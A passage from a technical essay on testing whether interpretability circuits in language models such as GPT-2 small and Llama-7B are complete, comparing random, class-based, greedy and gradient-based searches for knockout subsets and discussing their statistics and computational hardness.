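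The matched failures are more convincing and easier to interpret than the unmatched ones. Given a matched sentence in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace, the model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob". One of the ten worst unmatched pairs has a divergence of 13.50, but the model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first in the listed logits, which is hard to reconcile with such a large divergence.

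Kisses and necklaces were especially common among the bad cases. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears, but they have not identified those parts. Some failures may be due more to the substitute prompt. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs shared the same substitute prompt, which pulled the circuit towards "file", a parameter in that prompt. This looks like spoofing, but it also shows that components outside the circuit can strongly affect the answer.

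They also worked out how many samples such a search needs. A tester who uses the sample's 96th percentile as an upper bound on the true 95th percentile needs 1,282 independent pairs to be 95% confident in the bound. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a smaller margin takes 31,236. Their own million pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts. This method cannot bound the maximum at any sample size.

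This search varies the prompt and always leaves K empty, while a completeness test varies K and averages over prompts, so each can miss what the other finds. In the imaginary model with two identical paths, a circuit with only one path gives the right answer on every prompt, so no prompt reveals the missing path until the tester knocks out the included one. A completeness test, in turn, can overlook a missing head that matters only when the gift is a kiss, which happens in one prompt out of fifty. Even if some K produces a gap of 3 on those prompts, they add only 0.06 to the average.

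A combined search looks for the K and the prompt x that together maximise the distance between the outputs of C∖K and M∖K on x. Trying all 67 million subsets of the IOI circuit on a million pairs would take about 6.7 × 10¹³ comparisons. An alternating search takes fewer. It finds a bad K on a batch of prompts, then finds the prompts on which that K does worst, and then searches for a new K on those prompts. A maximum over both K and x is even more exposed to chance and spoofing than a maximum over one, so it is safer to report a high percentile over fresh prompts than the single worst case.

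## Random subsets and whole classes of heads

Wang and colleagues could not score all 67 million subsets of the IOI circuit, so they drew ten uniformly at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and built ten more subsets with a greedy search. Random draws and class removals take little compute and need no optimisation, and some later studies have used nothing else. In the IOI study, neither method exposed the large gaps that the greedy search found.

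### What a run of small scores rules out

To draw a subset K of the circuit uniformly at random, the tester includes each component with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The tester then computes the incompleteness score for K and repeats with a new draw.

A subset is bad if its score exceeds the tester's threshold, and b is the fraction of all subsets that are bad. The probability that n random draws include no bad subset is (1 − b)ⁿ. For ten draws, this stays above 5% until b reaches 26%. If none of the ten scores exceeds the threshold, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about a quarter of the subsets are bad, which for the IOI circuit is about 17 million. With more draws, this limit falls to roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 draws.

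No practical number of uniform draws can rule out a single bad subset among 67 million. For this reason, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) call random sampling of K an unreliable approximation in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They instead measure completeness by removing the whole circuit.

The subsets that expose a missing component also tend to be ones that uniform draws rarely produce.

### Most random subsets remove too much

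If the set K of heads to remove is drawn uniformly from all subsets of 26 heads, it contains 13 heads on average, and 83% of draws contain between 10 and 16. Only about 1.4% of subsets have seven heads or fewer, and about one in 22,700 has three or fewer. Ten draws have a 14% chance of including at least one subset with seven heads or fewer.

Removing half the circuit can stop both networks from doing the task. In the IOI circuit, the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to turn their attention away from the wrong name. Suppose that a head outside the circuit can replace the name movers but depends on the same signal. If K contains the name movers and most of the S-inhibition heads, the replacement head still runs in the full model but lacks the signal it needs. Both networks then score near zero, so the gap between them is small even though the circuit is missing a head. This is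 called a *floor effect*. With a measure such as accuracy, which can't be negative, the gap can't exceed the higher of the two scores.

Researchers who use random knockouts for other purposes have had the same problem. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) estimates each component's effect by knocking out many random subsets. It warns that removing too large a subset can lower performance so much that the damaged model no longer represents the original.

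Floor effects don't hide every omission. In the imaginary model with two identical, separate paths, suppose the known path is a chain of five heads, all of them necessary. Removing any nonempty K breaks the chain and leaves the other path untouched, so 31 of the 32 equally likely choices of K reveal the missing path. Uniform draws are therefore good at finding a mechanism that works independently of the circuit, but much worse at finding a substitute that works only while the rest of the circuit is running.

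### A substitute may need a particular combination

Suppose an outside head takes over only when all three name movers are removed, and works only when all four S-inhibition heads are kept. A uniform draw removes all three name movers with probability 1/8 and keeps all four S-inhibition heads with probability 1/16, so it does both with probability 1/128. In general, if exposing a substitute requires removing s particular heads and keeping p others, a uniform draw succeeds with probability 2^−(s+p), whether the circuit's other heads are removed or kept.

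| Heads that must be in the right state (s + p) | Chance per draw | Chance that ten draws succeed | Draws needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 74% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 27% | 95 |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 7.5% | 382 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1% | 3,067 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.03% | 98,163 |

Each additional required head halves the chance that a random draw meets the requirement and doubles the number of draws needed. Ten draws are enough only for a substitute with very few requirements.

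The example with seven heads is deliberately strict. If any two of the four S-inhibition heads were enough, a uniform draw would keep at least two with probability 11/16, and the chance that a draw meets all the conditions would rise from 1/128 to 11/128. At least one of ten draws would then meet them 59% of the time. Since a tester doesn't know how strict the requirement is, small scores from ten draws could mean either that no substitute exists or that no draw met the conditions for one.

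### Averages hide the worst draw

Even when random sampling draws a bad subset, averaging the scores can hide it. Suppose a circuit has 128 subsets, and the one that exposes the substitute scores 3 while the others each score 0.2. The mean score is then only 0.22.

The standard deviation doesn't solve this problem. For the Goat-7B entity-tracking circuit, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports a mean score of 0.06 over 20 random subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Nineteen scores of about 0.05 and one slightly above 0.3 would produce the same mean and standard deviation. The tester should therefore report the maximum and the number of draws.

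### Partial redundancy is easier to catch

So far the substitute has been all-or-nothing. Suppose instead that an outside head contributes more as more name movers are removed, so that the gap is 0.3 with one removed, 0.6 with two and 0.9 with all three. A uniform draw removes at least one name mover with probability 7/8, so the tester will usually see some gap without having to hit one exact combination. The average gap is 0.45.

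This explains why random draws can miss one incomplete circuit and easily expose another. Random draws revealed large gaps for the naïve IOI circuit, which omits the backup name movers. A graded gap is still easy to underestimate, because the average gap in this example is only half the maximum. Sampling noise can also hide it if the tester averages F over too few prompts.

### Better ways to sample

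One improvement is to put each head into K with a probability q lower than 1/2. The chance of removing s particular heads and keeping p others is then qˢ(1 − q)ᵖ, which is highest at q = s/(s + p). For s = 3 and p = 4, the best q is 3/7, so lowering q gains almost nothing. But if a substitute needs 20 other heads to keep working, still with s = 3, a uniform draw exposes it about once in 8.4 million attempts, while draws with q = 3/23, or about 0.13, expose it about once in 7,400.

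The tester doesn't know s or p in advance, so the safer choice is to *stratify* by size, drawing a fixed number of subsets of each size. Twenty subsets of every size from 1 to 25 would take 500 draws, and 140 of them would have seven heads or fewer, compared with about seven such subsets in 500 uniform draws. Reporting the largest score at each size also shows where the floor begins, because beyond some size both networks fail whichever heads K contains.

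The tester can try every small subset of heads. The IOI circuit has 2,951 non-empty subsets of up to three heads, and testing them all takes 49 minutes at one subset per second. One of these tests removes the three name movers alone, a subset that a uniform draw produces on average once in 67 million attempts. Adding every subset of four heads brings the total to about five hours.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of the roles of attention heads, combines several of these ideas, although it doesn't test completeness. Its main pass used 256 random masks that each switched off 32 heads. A follow-up used 1,024 masks of 8 heads, to reduce the confusion from removing so many at once. For each set of five heads selected as important, the study also measured all 31 non-empty subsets.

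Complete enumeration is practical for somewhat larger sets too. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluated all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using 2,048 pairs of prompts. They then did the same for five models with the same architecture. They measured whether copying a subset's outputs from one prompt into another changes the model's answer to match the first prompt, which tests sufficiency, not completeness. A completeness test on 14 heads would cover the same number of subsets but need two damaged networks for each. A tester who can narrow a circuit down to the 14 heads they most suspect can therefore find the exact worst subset of those heads, but the search doesn't cover subsets that include other heads.

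Testing small subsets can't entirely replace testing large ones. If the model had a ninth backup name mover that activated only after the three name movers and the other eight backups were removed, no K with fewer than eleven heads would expose it. A uniform draw removes all eleven heads once in 2,048 attempts on average, and some of those draws would also remove the S-inhibition heads that the ninth backup needs.

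### Removing one class at a time

Researchers who know what the heads do can choose K by function instead of at random. In a class removal, K is every head assigned to one function, such as all the name movers or all the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues expect the circuit to perform badly without a whole class, while redundant components may keep the full model working. The IOI circuit requires seven tests, one for each class. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a later study of the same task, uses only class removal to compute its incompleteness scores.

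Removing a class also leaves the other classes intact, and a substitute may need exactly those heads. In the example with seven heads, removing the name movers meets both conditions, because it switches off all three name movers and keeps all four S-inhibition heads. This takes one test, whereas uniform sampling would need 382 draws to include the same subset with 95% confidence.

However, the test's reliability depends on how well the analyst has labeled the heads. Removing the name movers from both the 26-head circuit and the full model leaves eight backups running in each. Both then still perform well, which can hide the imaginary ninth backup. Removing only the backups doesn't help either, because the name movers still work, so the tester has to remove both classes together to expose the ninth backup. The seven classes have only 128 combinations, including the empty one, so a tester can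 try them all in about two minutes at one subset per second.

Heads in the same class can also behave differently. When Wang and colleagues examined the eight backup name movers before any knockout, four closely resembled name movers. Two attended to both names equally and copied them, one mainly copied the first occurrence of the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. If a head missing from the circuit replaces only one of these kinds, removing all eight may also remove other heads that the missing head depends on.

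Labelling heads by one conspicuous behaviour can miss much of a function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred before. In each of several models, the study identified the five heads that most clearly attend in the induction pattern on repeated random text. Knocking out these five removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repetition, depending on the model, so other heads must account for the rest. An analyst who knew only these five might put a few of the others in different classes, and removing the "induction class" from a circuit would then leave part of the function in place.

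Removing a large class of heads brings back the floor effect. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* avoids this in its minimality test, which checks whether each head matters, by knocking out at most 30% of the other heads in the group. Removing a whole large group would make performance collapse too far for any single head to restore it. The paper's completeness test still removes whole groups. A tester could also remove a quarter, half and three quarters of a large class, and look for a gap between the two networks before both fail.

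Removing a whole class of heads also requires first sorting the heads into classes. Automated methods often return a list of heads or edges with no explanation of what each one does, so a tester who uses them can group the components only by position, layer or similarity.

### The entity-tracking circuits

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* tests its entity-tracking circuits by removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, but does not use a greedy search. Chance accuracy for these circuits is 0.14. The paper names the four groups of heads after their functions. *Value fetchers* retrieve the object's name. *Position detectors* find the object's position in the prompt, and *position transmitters* pass it to the value fetchers. *Structure readers* attend mainly to words in their own part of the prompt, but the study could not establish their function.

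The table gives the accuracy of the circuit and the full model after each removal, with F averaged over 500 prompts. With nothing removed, the circuit and the full model both score 0.66 for Llama-7B, while for Goat-7B the circuit scores 0.81 and the full model 0.82. The random rows are means over 10 subsets for Llama-7B and 20 for Goat-7B.

| Model | K | Heads in K | Circuit without K | Full model without K | Incompleteness score |
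| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | Random subsets | varies | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama-7B | Value fetchers | 40 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama-7B | Position transmitters | 7 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Llama-7B | Position detectors | 20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Llama-7B | Structure readers | 5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Goat-7B | Random subsets | varies | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Goat-7B | Value fetchers | 68 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
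| Goat-7B | Position transmitters | 28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Goat-7B | Position detectors | 40 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Goat-7B | Structure readers | 39 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The smallest score for Llama-7B, 0.02 for the position detectors, is also the least informative. Removing these heads leaves both networks near zero, so the score could not have exceeded 0.04 whatever the circuit omits. The small scores for Goat-7B are also weak evidence of completeness, because removing the position detectors or the position transmitters leaves both networks below chance, and the random removals leave both close to chance on average.

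The structure readers provide much better evidence, because the circuit and the model still work without them. In Goat-7B, removing 39 heads from each leaves both accuracies above 0.6 and within 0.01 of each other. In Llama-7B, removing only five heads lowers the circuit's accuracy by 0.20 and the model's by 0.08. The resulting gap of 0.12 is 18% of the intact model's accuracy, and the circuit and the model are both still well above chance.

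The other two large gaps in Llama-7B are harder to interpret. When either the value fetchers or the position transmitters are removed, the model scores a little above chance and the circuit scores almost zero. Picking one of the prompt's seven objects at random would score 14%, so the circuit has probably lost the ability to name an object from the prompt, not just the ability to keep track of the boxes. Heads outside the circuit certainly matter here, but they may contribute general competence as well as a substitute for the missing step.

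The study concludes that the Llama-7B circuit is not perfectly complete, and that additional heads or backup heads could account for the gaps. For Goat-7B, the four small scores in the table support the study's verdict of "nearly complete" less than they seem to, because only the structure readers' score compares two networks that could still do the task.

Random subsets can miss a large gap between a circuit and the full model, as they did for the study's third circuit. This circuit comes from FLoat-7B, a model fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data as Goat-7B by a different method. The mean score over 20 random subsets was 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Removing the 68 value fetchers lowered the circuit's accuracy to 0.08 but left the full model at 0.51, a gap of 0.43, which is more than half of the intact model's accuracy of 0.82. If each head enters K with probability 1/2, a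 random subset of this 175-head circuit contains all the value fetchers about once in 3 × 10²⁰ draws.

### Bounds from subset sampling

Random subsets can support a formal guarantee, but about a different quantity. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) look for the components with the largest individual effects on a model's output. Applying resample ablation to each component in turn would measure these effects directly, but it takes one run of the model per component, and a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron positions on a 1,024-token prompt. Their method instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, then measures only the components with the highest estimates.

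Gradient estimates can miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues use random subsets to bound the effect of any components the estimates missed. The procedure has four steps.

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
2. Draw many random subsets of the rest, including each component independently with a small probability p. Replace the outputs of each whole subset and record the effect.
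3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
4. Use a t-test to find the smallest threshold θ at which the data reject, for every remaining component, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or more.

At the chosen confidence level, no remaining component then has an average individual effect above θ. Each draw provides information about every component, so the tester doesn't have to measure them separately.

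The estimate in the third step assumes that effects roughly add up, so that removing two components does about as much as the sum of removing each. Kramár and colleagues also work out what happens if pairs of components interact. If σ(n, m) is the extra effect of removing n and m together, then on average the estimate for n equals

(effect of n alone) + p × (sum of σ(n, m) over all other components m)

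A small p keeps the second term small. They tried p = 0.01 and p = 0.03 after finding that larger values consistently did worse.

The second term is a problem for completeness, however. The low inclusion probability that makes the method accurate for single components also makes it nearly unable to detect redundancy. Suppose two components form an OR arrangement, so that the score falls by 3 logits only when both are off. With p = 0.01, both are in the same subset once in 10,000 draws, and the expected estimate for each is −0.03. A bound of 0.05 on individual effects would be correct, but the pair's effect is 60 times that bound.

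Small effects can add up to a large one even without redundancy. Gao and Gao describe about twenty "writer" heads in Qwen3-4B that copy the class of an example sentence into the position of its label. No writer head accounts for more than 5% of the effect of changing the sentence, but the top twenty together account for between 64% and 92%.

The same arithmetic applies to the incompleteness score. Let δ(v) be the extra damage to the circuit, compared with the model, when the tester removes the component v alone. If effects added up exactly in both networks, then

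F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) = [F(M) − F(C)] + Σ δ(v), summed over the components v in K

No search would be needed in that case. The worst K would contain either all the components with positive δ or all those with negative δ, and 26 single removals would identify them. But a bound on each δ would be a weak guarantee. If every δ in the IOI circuit were at most 0.1 in size, the gap could be as large as 0.46 + 26 × 0.1 = 3.06, or 86% of the full model's logit difference. With backups or OR arrangements, effects aren't additive, and even this bound may not hold.

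The bound by Kramár and colleagues also covers only effects in the full model, whereas δ compares two networks. A tester can use the bound to check that no head left out of a circuit has a large individual effect while the rest of the model is working, but a backup head would pass that check.

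## Greedy and gradient-based search for the worst subset

A search chooses each new subset using the scores of those it has already tested. Wang and colleagues' greedy search builds the subset K one component at a time. A newer method uses gradient descent to adjust all the edges of a circuit together. Both need far fewer evaluations than trying every subset, but neither is certain to find the worst K.

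### The greedy algorithm line by line

Wang and colleagues print the procedure as Algorithm 3 in their appendix. In words, its lines are:

1. Start with K = ∅.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 5 N times.
3. Draw k components uniformly at random from the part of the circuit that is not yet in K. These are the candidates.
4. Compute a score for each candidate, and pick the candidate with the highest.
5. Add that candidate to K.
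6. End the loop.
7. Return K.

They used k = 10 for the 26-head circuit and k = 5 for the 13-head naïve circuit so that both searches would be about equally random. In both searches, the first step considers 38% of the heads. The share rises as K grows, and once K contains six of the 26 heads, ten candidates are half of the remaining heads. The appendix gives no value for N, but the four sets it lists contain between four and seven heads.

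The team ran the procedure ten times and kept the sets with the largest incompleteness scores, choosing from intermediate sets as well as final ones. The appendix gives the number kept as five, while the caption of the scatter plot mentions ten. Including intermediate sets matters because the gap can shrink as K grows. A run may reach a set that ruins the circuit but not the model, then add another head that ruins the model too. Line 7 returns only the final K, so a tester who follows the printed algorithm would discard the earlier, higher-scoring set.

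### Two versions of line 4

In the main text, Wang and colleagues write that they optimised K node by node to maximise the incompleteness score. That requires picking the candidate v with the largest value of

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(M∖(K∪{v}))|

The printed line 4 instead picks the candidate with the largest value of

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

This is the change in the circuit's own performance from adding v to K, and it doesn't involve the full model. I will call the two versions the *incompleteness rule* and the *printed rule*. The printed expression is identical to the minimality score that Wang and colleagues plot elsewhere in the paper, so it may be a misprint. Anyone repeating the search should check the released code, Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, whose completeness.py notebook implements the completeness functions and generates the plots.

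To see why the choice matters, write K′ for K∪{v}. Adding v changes the signed gap between model and circuit by

[F(M∖K′) − F(M∖K)] − [F(C∖K′) − F(C∖K)]

The printed rule uses only the size of the second bracket, so it tends to select the heads that the circuit depends on most. The full model often depends on the same heads, and removing them can reduce the performance of both networks to its minimum, leaving no gap between them.

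The discrepancy does not undermine the large gaps that Wang and colleagues report, because they ranked the sets they found by the usual incompleteness score.

### An example where the rules disagree

Suppose the output needs component d and at least one of a, b and x. The score is 1 when the network can produce the output and 0 when it can't. A researcher has found the circuit {a, b, d} and missed x.

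| K | Circuit without K | Full model without K | Incompleteness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {b} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {d} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, d} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {b, d} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, b, d} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only K = {a, b} exposes x, because a smaller K leaves the circuit with a or b, and any K containing d breaks both networks.

Suppose first that every component is a candidate at every step. Under the printed rule, removing a or b changes the circuit's score by 0, while removing d changes it by 1. The search therefore removes d, and after that every K scores 0, so even repeated runs never find the gap.

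Under the incompleteness rule, the search starts with a tie between {a}, {b} and {d}, which all score 0. If it picks a, then adding b gives a score of 1 and adding d gives 0, so it picks b and exposes x. Starting with b works the same way. The search fails only if it starts with d, so with random tie-breaking it succeeds two times in three.

Drawing the candidates at random changes these odds.

| Candidates per step (k) | Success with the printed rule | Success with the incompleteness rule |
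| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 |

With k = 1, there is nothing to compare, so both rules remove components in random order. More candidates help the incompleteness rule but hurt the printed rule, which has more chances to pick d. Restarts offset much of this harm. With k = 2, ten runs find the gap 84% of the time under the printed rule and more than 99.99% of the time under the incompleteness rule. If Wang and colleagues used the printed rule, the search may have worked because of the random candidates and the ten runs.

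### The cost of a search

The cost is easiest to count in evaluations of F, where one evaluation means averaging the performance of one damaged network over all the prompts. The incompleteness rule needs two evaluations for each candidate, one for the circuit and one for the full model. A search with k candidates per step, N steps and R runs therefore takes

2 × k × N × R evaluations

or 2,000 if all three numbers are 10. The printed rule needs only the circuit's score for each candidate, plus one evaluation of the full model per step to score the intermediate set. That makes (k + 1) × N × R, or 1,100.

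Scoring every subset of the 26-head circuit would take 134 million evaluations, or about two years at the rate assumed earlier of one subset (two evaluations) per second. At the same rate, 2,000 evaluations take 17 minutes. The tester could even consider every remaining head at every step until the circuit is empty. For a circuit of n components, this takes n(n + 1) evaluations, which for 26 heads is 702, or about six minutes.

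The same approach is much less practical for edges. The largest copying circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted has 3,600 edges. Trying every remaining edge at every step would take 13 million evaluations, or 75 days at the same rate. Drawing ten candidates per step would take little compute, but the first step would consider less than 0.3% of the edges.

### Plateaus and restarts

A greedy search works best when the gap grows a little with each useful removal. Suppose ten heads must be removed before a head outside the circuit takes over fully, and each removal opens a tenth of the gap. A search that considers every head at each step then finds all ten in ten steps. Enumeration would take far longer, because there are 5.3 million ways to choose ten heads out of 26.

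The search has much more trouble on a *plateau*, where no single addition to K changes the gap. The tie at the start of the last example is a small plateau. Replacing d with 24 components that are all necessary makes the plateau larger and brings the circuit to 26 components. K = {a, b} is still the only subset of the 67 million that exposes x. With every component as a candidate, the search has 2 chances in 26 of starting with a or b. If it does, the next step always succeeds, because adding the other one opens the whole gap. One run therefore succeeds 7.7% of the time, and at least one of ten runs succeeds 55% of the time.

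This is much better than drawing subsets uniformly at random, but worse than testing every pair. Testing all 325 pairs in the circuit takes 650 evaluations and is certain to include {a, b}. If exposing x required removing three particular components instead of two, a greedy run would succeed 0.9% of the time, because it would have to guess two of them blindly on the plateau before the score could guide it to the third. A sensible combination is to score all the small subsets first and then start greedy runs from the best of them, or from every pair.

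A greedy search for a set of fixed size reaches at least 63% of the best possible score if adding an item never lowers the score and the amount an item adds never increases as the set grows. The incompleteness score meets neither condition, so this guarantee doesn't apply. In the three-component example, adding d to {a, b} lowers the score from 1 to 0, and b adds nothing to the empty set but adds 1 once a is in K.

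Random candidates make the search less likely to succeed on a plateau. With k = 10 in the 26-component example, the second step includes the one useful component only 40% of the time, so the success rate of ten runs drops from 55% to 27%. Without random candidates, however, the ten runs might all be the same. Measured scores almost never tie exactly, because F is an average over a finite sample of prompts, so on a plateau the sampling noise determines which component scores best. If every run uses the same prompts and considers every component, every run picks the same one. The same happens with exact ties if the code always takes the first of the tied components.

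Random candidates can also help the search avoid removing a head that rules out a larger gap later. Suppose removing one head opens a gap of 0.2 but also disables a head outside the circuit that could have produced a gap of 3. A search that considers every head may remove that head first in every run. If the search instead considers ten random candidates out of 26, that head is missing from the first step 62% of the time, so some runs can start with a different one.

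The tester can also search in the opposite direction, starting with K = C and returning components to both networks one at a time. In the three-component example, returning d immediately raises the gap from 0 to 1, while returning a or b doesn't. This direction is useful when an outside component can work with only a few of the circuit's components. It does badly in the 26-component version, where no gap appears until the search has returned all 24 necessary components.

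### Learning a mask by gradient descent

For circuits with thousands of edges, the open-source library AutoCircuit has a method that adjusts all the edges at once (documented in *Train same under knockouts*). The method gives each edge an adjustable number, and these numbers form a *mask* that controls which edges the method knocks out. The method then trains the mask to maximize the difference between the circuit and the full model.

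Each training step runs the model twice on the same batch of prompts:

1. For the circuit, the code knocks out every edge outside the circuit and lets the mask control the edges inside it. This gives the output of C∖K.
2. For the full model, the code keeps every outside edge working and again lets the mask control the circuit's edges. This gives the output of M∖K.

Both runs take their replacement values from the same stored outputs, so the knockout method matches between the two terms. The code then computes a loss and uses Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, to adjust the mask so that the loss falls. By default, the loss is

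−(KL divergence between the two outputs) + λ × (size penalty)

A lower loss therefore means a larger difference between the networks. The size penalty is 0 if K has at most a fifth as many edges as the circuit, and above that it grows in proportion to the excess. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, the target is 200, so a K with 300 edges has a penalty of 0.5. The tester chooses the penalty's weight λ, and the documentation allows 0. With λ = 0, the search has no explicit limit on the size of K, but a K that ruins both networks in the same way does not lower the loss, because their outputs become similar.

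Gradient descent needs a quantity that varies smoothly, but an edge is either on or off. The recommended setting, *hard concrete*, therefore draws a random value from 0 to 1 for each edge, using a distribution that training adjusts. Many of the values are exactly 0 or 1. The runs of the circuit and the full model should use the same draw, because otherwise they would lose slightly different edges and part of the measured gap would be noise.

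#### The signed option

If the tester replaces the KL divergence with the logit difference, the code maximises the full model's average logit difference minus the circuit's, without taking the absolute value. Suppose one K leaves the model at 3 and the circuit at 1, while another leaves the model at 1 and the circuit at 3.5. The incompleteness scores are 2 and 2.5, so the second K is worse by Wang and colleagues' definition. The signed values are 2 and −2.5, so maximising them favours the first K and moves the search away from the second.

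This option therefore steers the search toward cases where outside components help with the task and away from cases where they hurt. To cover both, the tester has to run the search again with the sign reversed. The KL option can find differences in either direction, including ones unrelated to the task.

#### Where gradients help and where they stall

Gradient descent can sometimes cross a plateau that stops a greedy search. Return to the circuit {a, b, d}, and let m be the degree to which the mask knocks out a component, from 0 (working) to 1 (off). If the components' partial effects multiply, the gap between the model and the circuit is

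(1 − m for d) × (m for a) × (m for b)

Suppose all three start at 0.1. The gap is only 0.009, but its slope is +0.09 for a, +0.09 for b and −0.01 for d. Gradient descent therefore turns a and b off and leaves d on, which is the right answer. A greedy search only tests removing one component completely at each step, so it cannot use these slopes.

This depends on how the network responds to partial knockouts. If a and b at half strength can together perform their whole function, the gap stays at exactly 0 until their values of m add to more than 1. The slope at the starting point is then 0, so gradient descent stalls too. Different starting values can lead to different masks, so this method also needs restarts.

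After training the mask, the code returns an ordering of edges to knock out rather than a subset, so the tester has to choose a cutoff, knock out the edges above it completely and compute the score again. A mask that half-removes 400 edges may produce a large loss that no actual subset K can reproduce. The code also trains the mask on the task's test prompts, so the tester needs another set of prompts for the final score.

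The main advantage of gradient-based search is that it takes less compute. A thousand training steps take 2,000 forward passes over batches, plus the backward passes, however many edges the circuit has. In a 3,600-edge circuit, a single greedy step that considers every edge takes 7,200 evaluations, each over the entire set of prompts. AutoCircuit's documentation includes no experimental results, so it doesn't show whether the method finds larger gaps than greedy search in practice.

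### The computational difficulty of the search

Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty entirely. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving every instance of it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that appear to have none. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves hardness results for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons. One result is that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a circuit below a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is to decide whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to one another. It turns the graph into a network with a neuron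 for each point and a neuron for each connection. A connection's neuron fires only if both of its points are present, and the output fires only if enough connection neurons do. The network then contains a small enough circuit exactly when the graph contains k such points.

Adolfi and colleagues also analyse problems about ablation, patching and robustness, but not the search for a K that separates a given circuit from the full model. This search is NP-hard too. For any Boolean formula, one can build a model whose circuit has one component per variable. Each component sends 1 when it works and 0 when the tester knocks it out. Components outside the circuit evaluate the formula on these signals and write the result to the output. The circuit alone always outputs 0. The full model without K outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true with the variables in K set to false and the others set to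 true. Finding a K with a gap of 1 between the two outputs therefore means finding values that make the formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

Restricting the search to faithful circuits doesn't make it easy. The circuit in this argument is perfectly faithful unless the formula is true when every variable is true, and one evaluation is enough to check that case.

These results concern the worst case over all possible networks and how the computation required grows with size. They rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network, unless the whole family of hard problems can also be solved quickly. They don't show that the search is hard for the 26 heads in GPT-2 small, where training may have produced redundancy that a simple search can find.

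### Methods with provable guarantees

Greedy methods work better when the pass-or-fail test of faithfulness is what Hadad and colleagues call *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes can never make it fail. A greedy procedure that removes one component at a time can otherwise stop at a circuit that still contains a removable group. If the test is monotonic, one pass through the components produces a circuit from which no group can be removed without making it fail.

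The same condition would simplify a completeness test. Suppose the measure is pass-or-fail and monotonic, and removing some set K breaks the circuit but not the full model. The tester can return components from K to both networks until returning any other component would fix the circuit. The full model still passes because it has only gained components. The tester therefore needs to check only the minimal breaking sets, which contain no smaller breaking set. The circuit {a, b, d} has two, {d} and {a, b}. Removing {d} also breaks the full model, but removing {a, b} does not, which exposes x. This takes two checks instead of eight, although a larger circuit can have an enormous number of minimal breaking sets.

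The IOI circuit is not monotonic in logit difference, the usual measure. The intact circuit scores about 3.1, and Wang and colleagues found that removing the two negative name movers raises this to 4.07. If the pass mark were 3.5, removing these heads would turn a fail into a pass.

Hadad and colleagues also search for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit in the network. They test groups in order of size, up to three components in their experiments. They then look for the smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set. If the test is monotonic and they have found enough blocking sets, the result is the smallest faithful circuit.

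The list of blocking sets is more useful for testing completeness than the smallest circuit, because it shows all the alternative components together. In the full three-component example, the smallest blocking sets are {d} and {a, b, x}, while the smallest circuit contains d and only one of a, b and x. GPT-2 small has about 498,000 groups of up to three heads. Testing them all by ordinary averaging over prompts would take about three days at two evaluations per second. This would catch OR arrangements of up to three heads but miss larger ones, such as the three name movers with their eight backups.

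Certifying the results over a continuous region of inputs takes far longer than testing them on sampled inputs. On Hadad and colleagues' small vision networks, greedy discovery took less than a third of a second on average with sampled inputs, and between 3 and 50 minutes with a verifier. Their verifier runs the circuit and the network side by side on the same input and bounds the difference between their outputs. In principle, a tester could add the on-or-off state of each component as another input to both, so that a single bound would cover every K. No one has demonstrated this for a language model, and verifiers still scale poorly to networks of that size.

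In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a different guarantee, which covers changes to the dataset of prompts. They run a circuit discovery method on many random subsamples of the dataset and count how often it includes each component. If the method includes or excludes a component consistently enough, they certify that decision, and otherwise they abstain. For example, if each subsample keeps a prompt with probability 0.1 and a decision needs more than 95% agreement, the certified decisions hold, with high confidence, for any dataset within five insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original.

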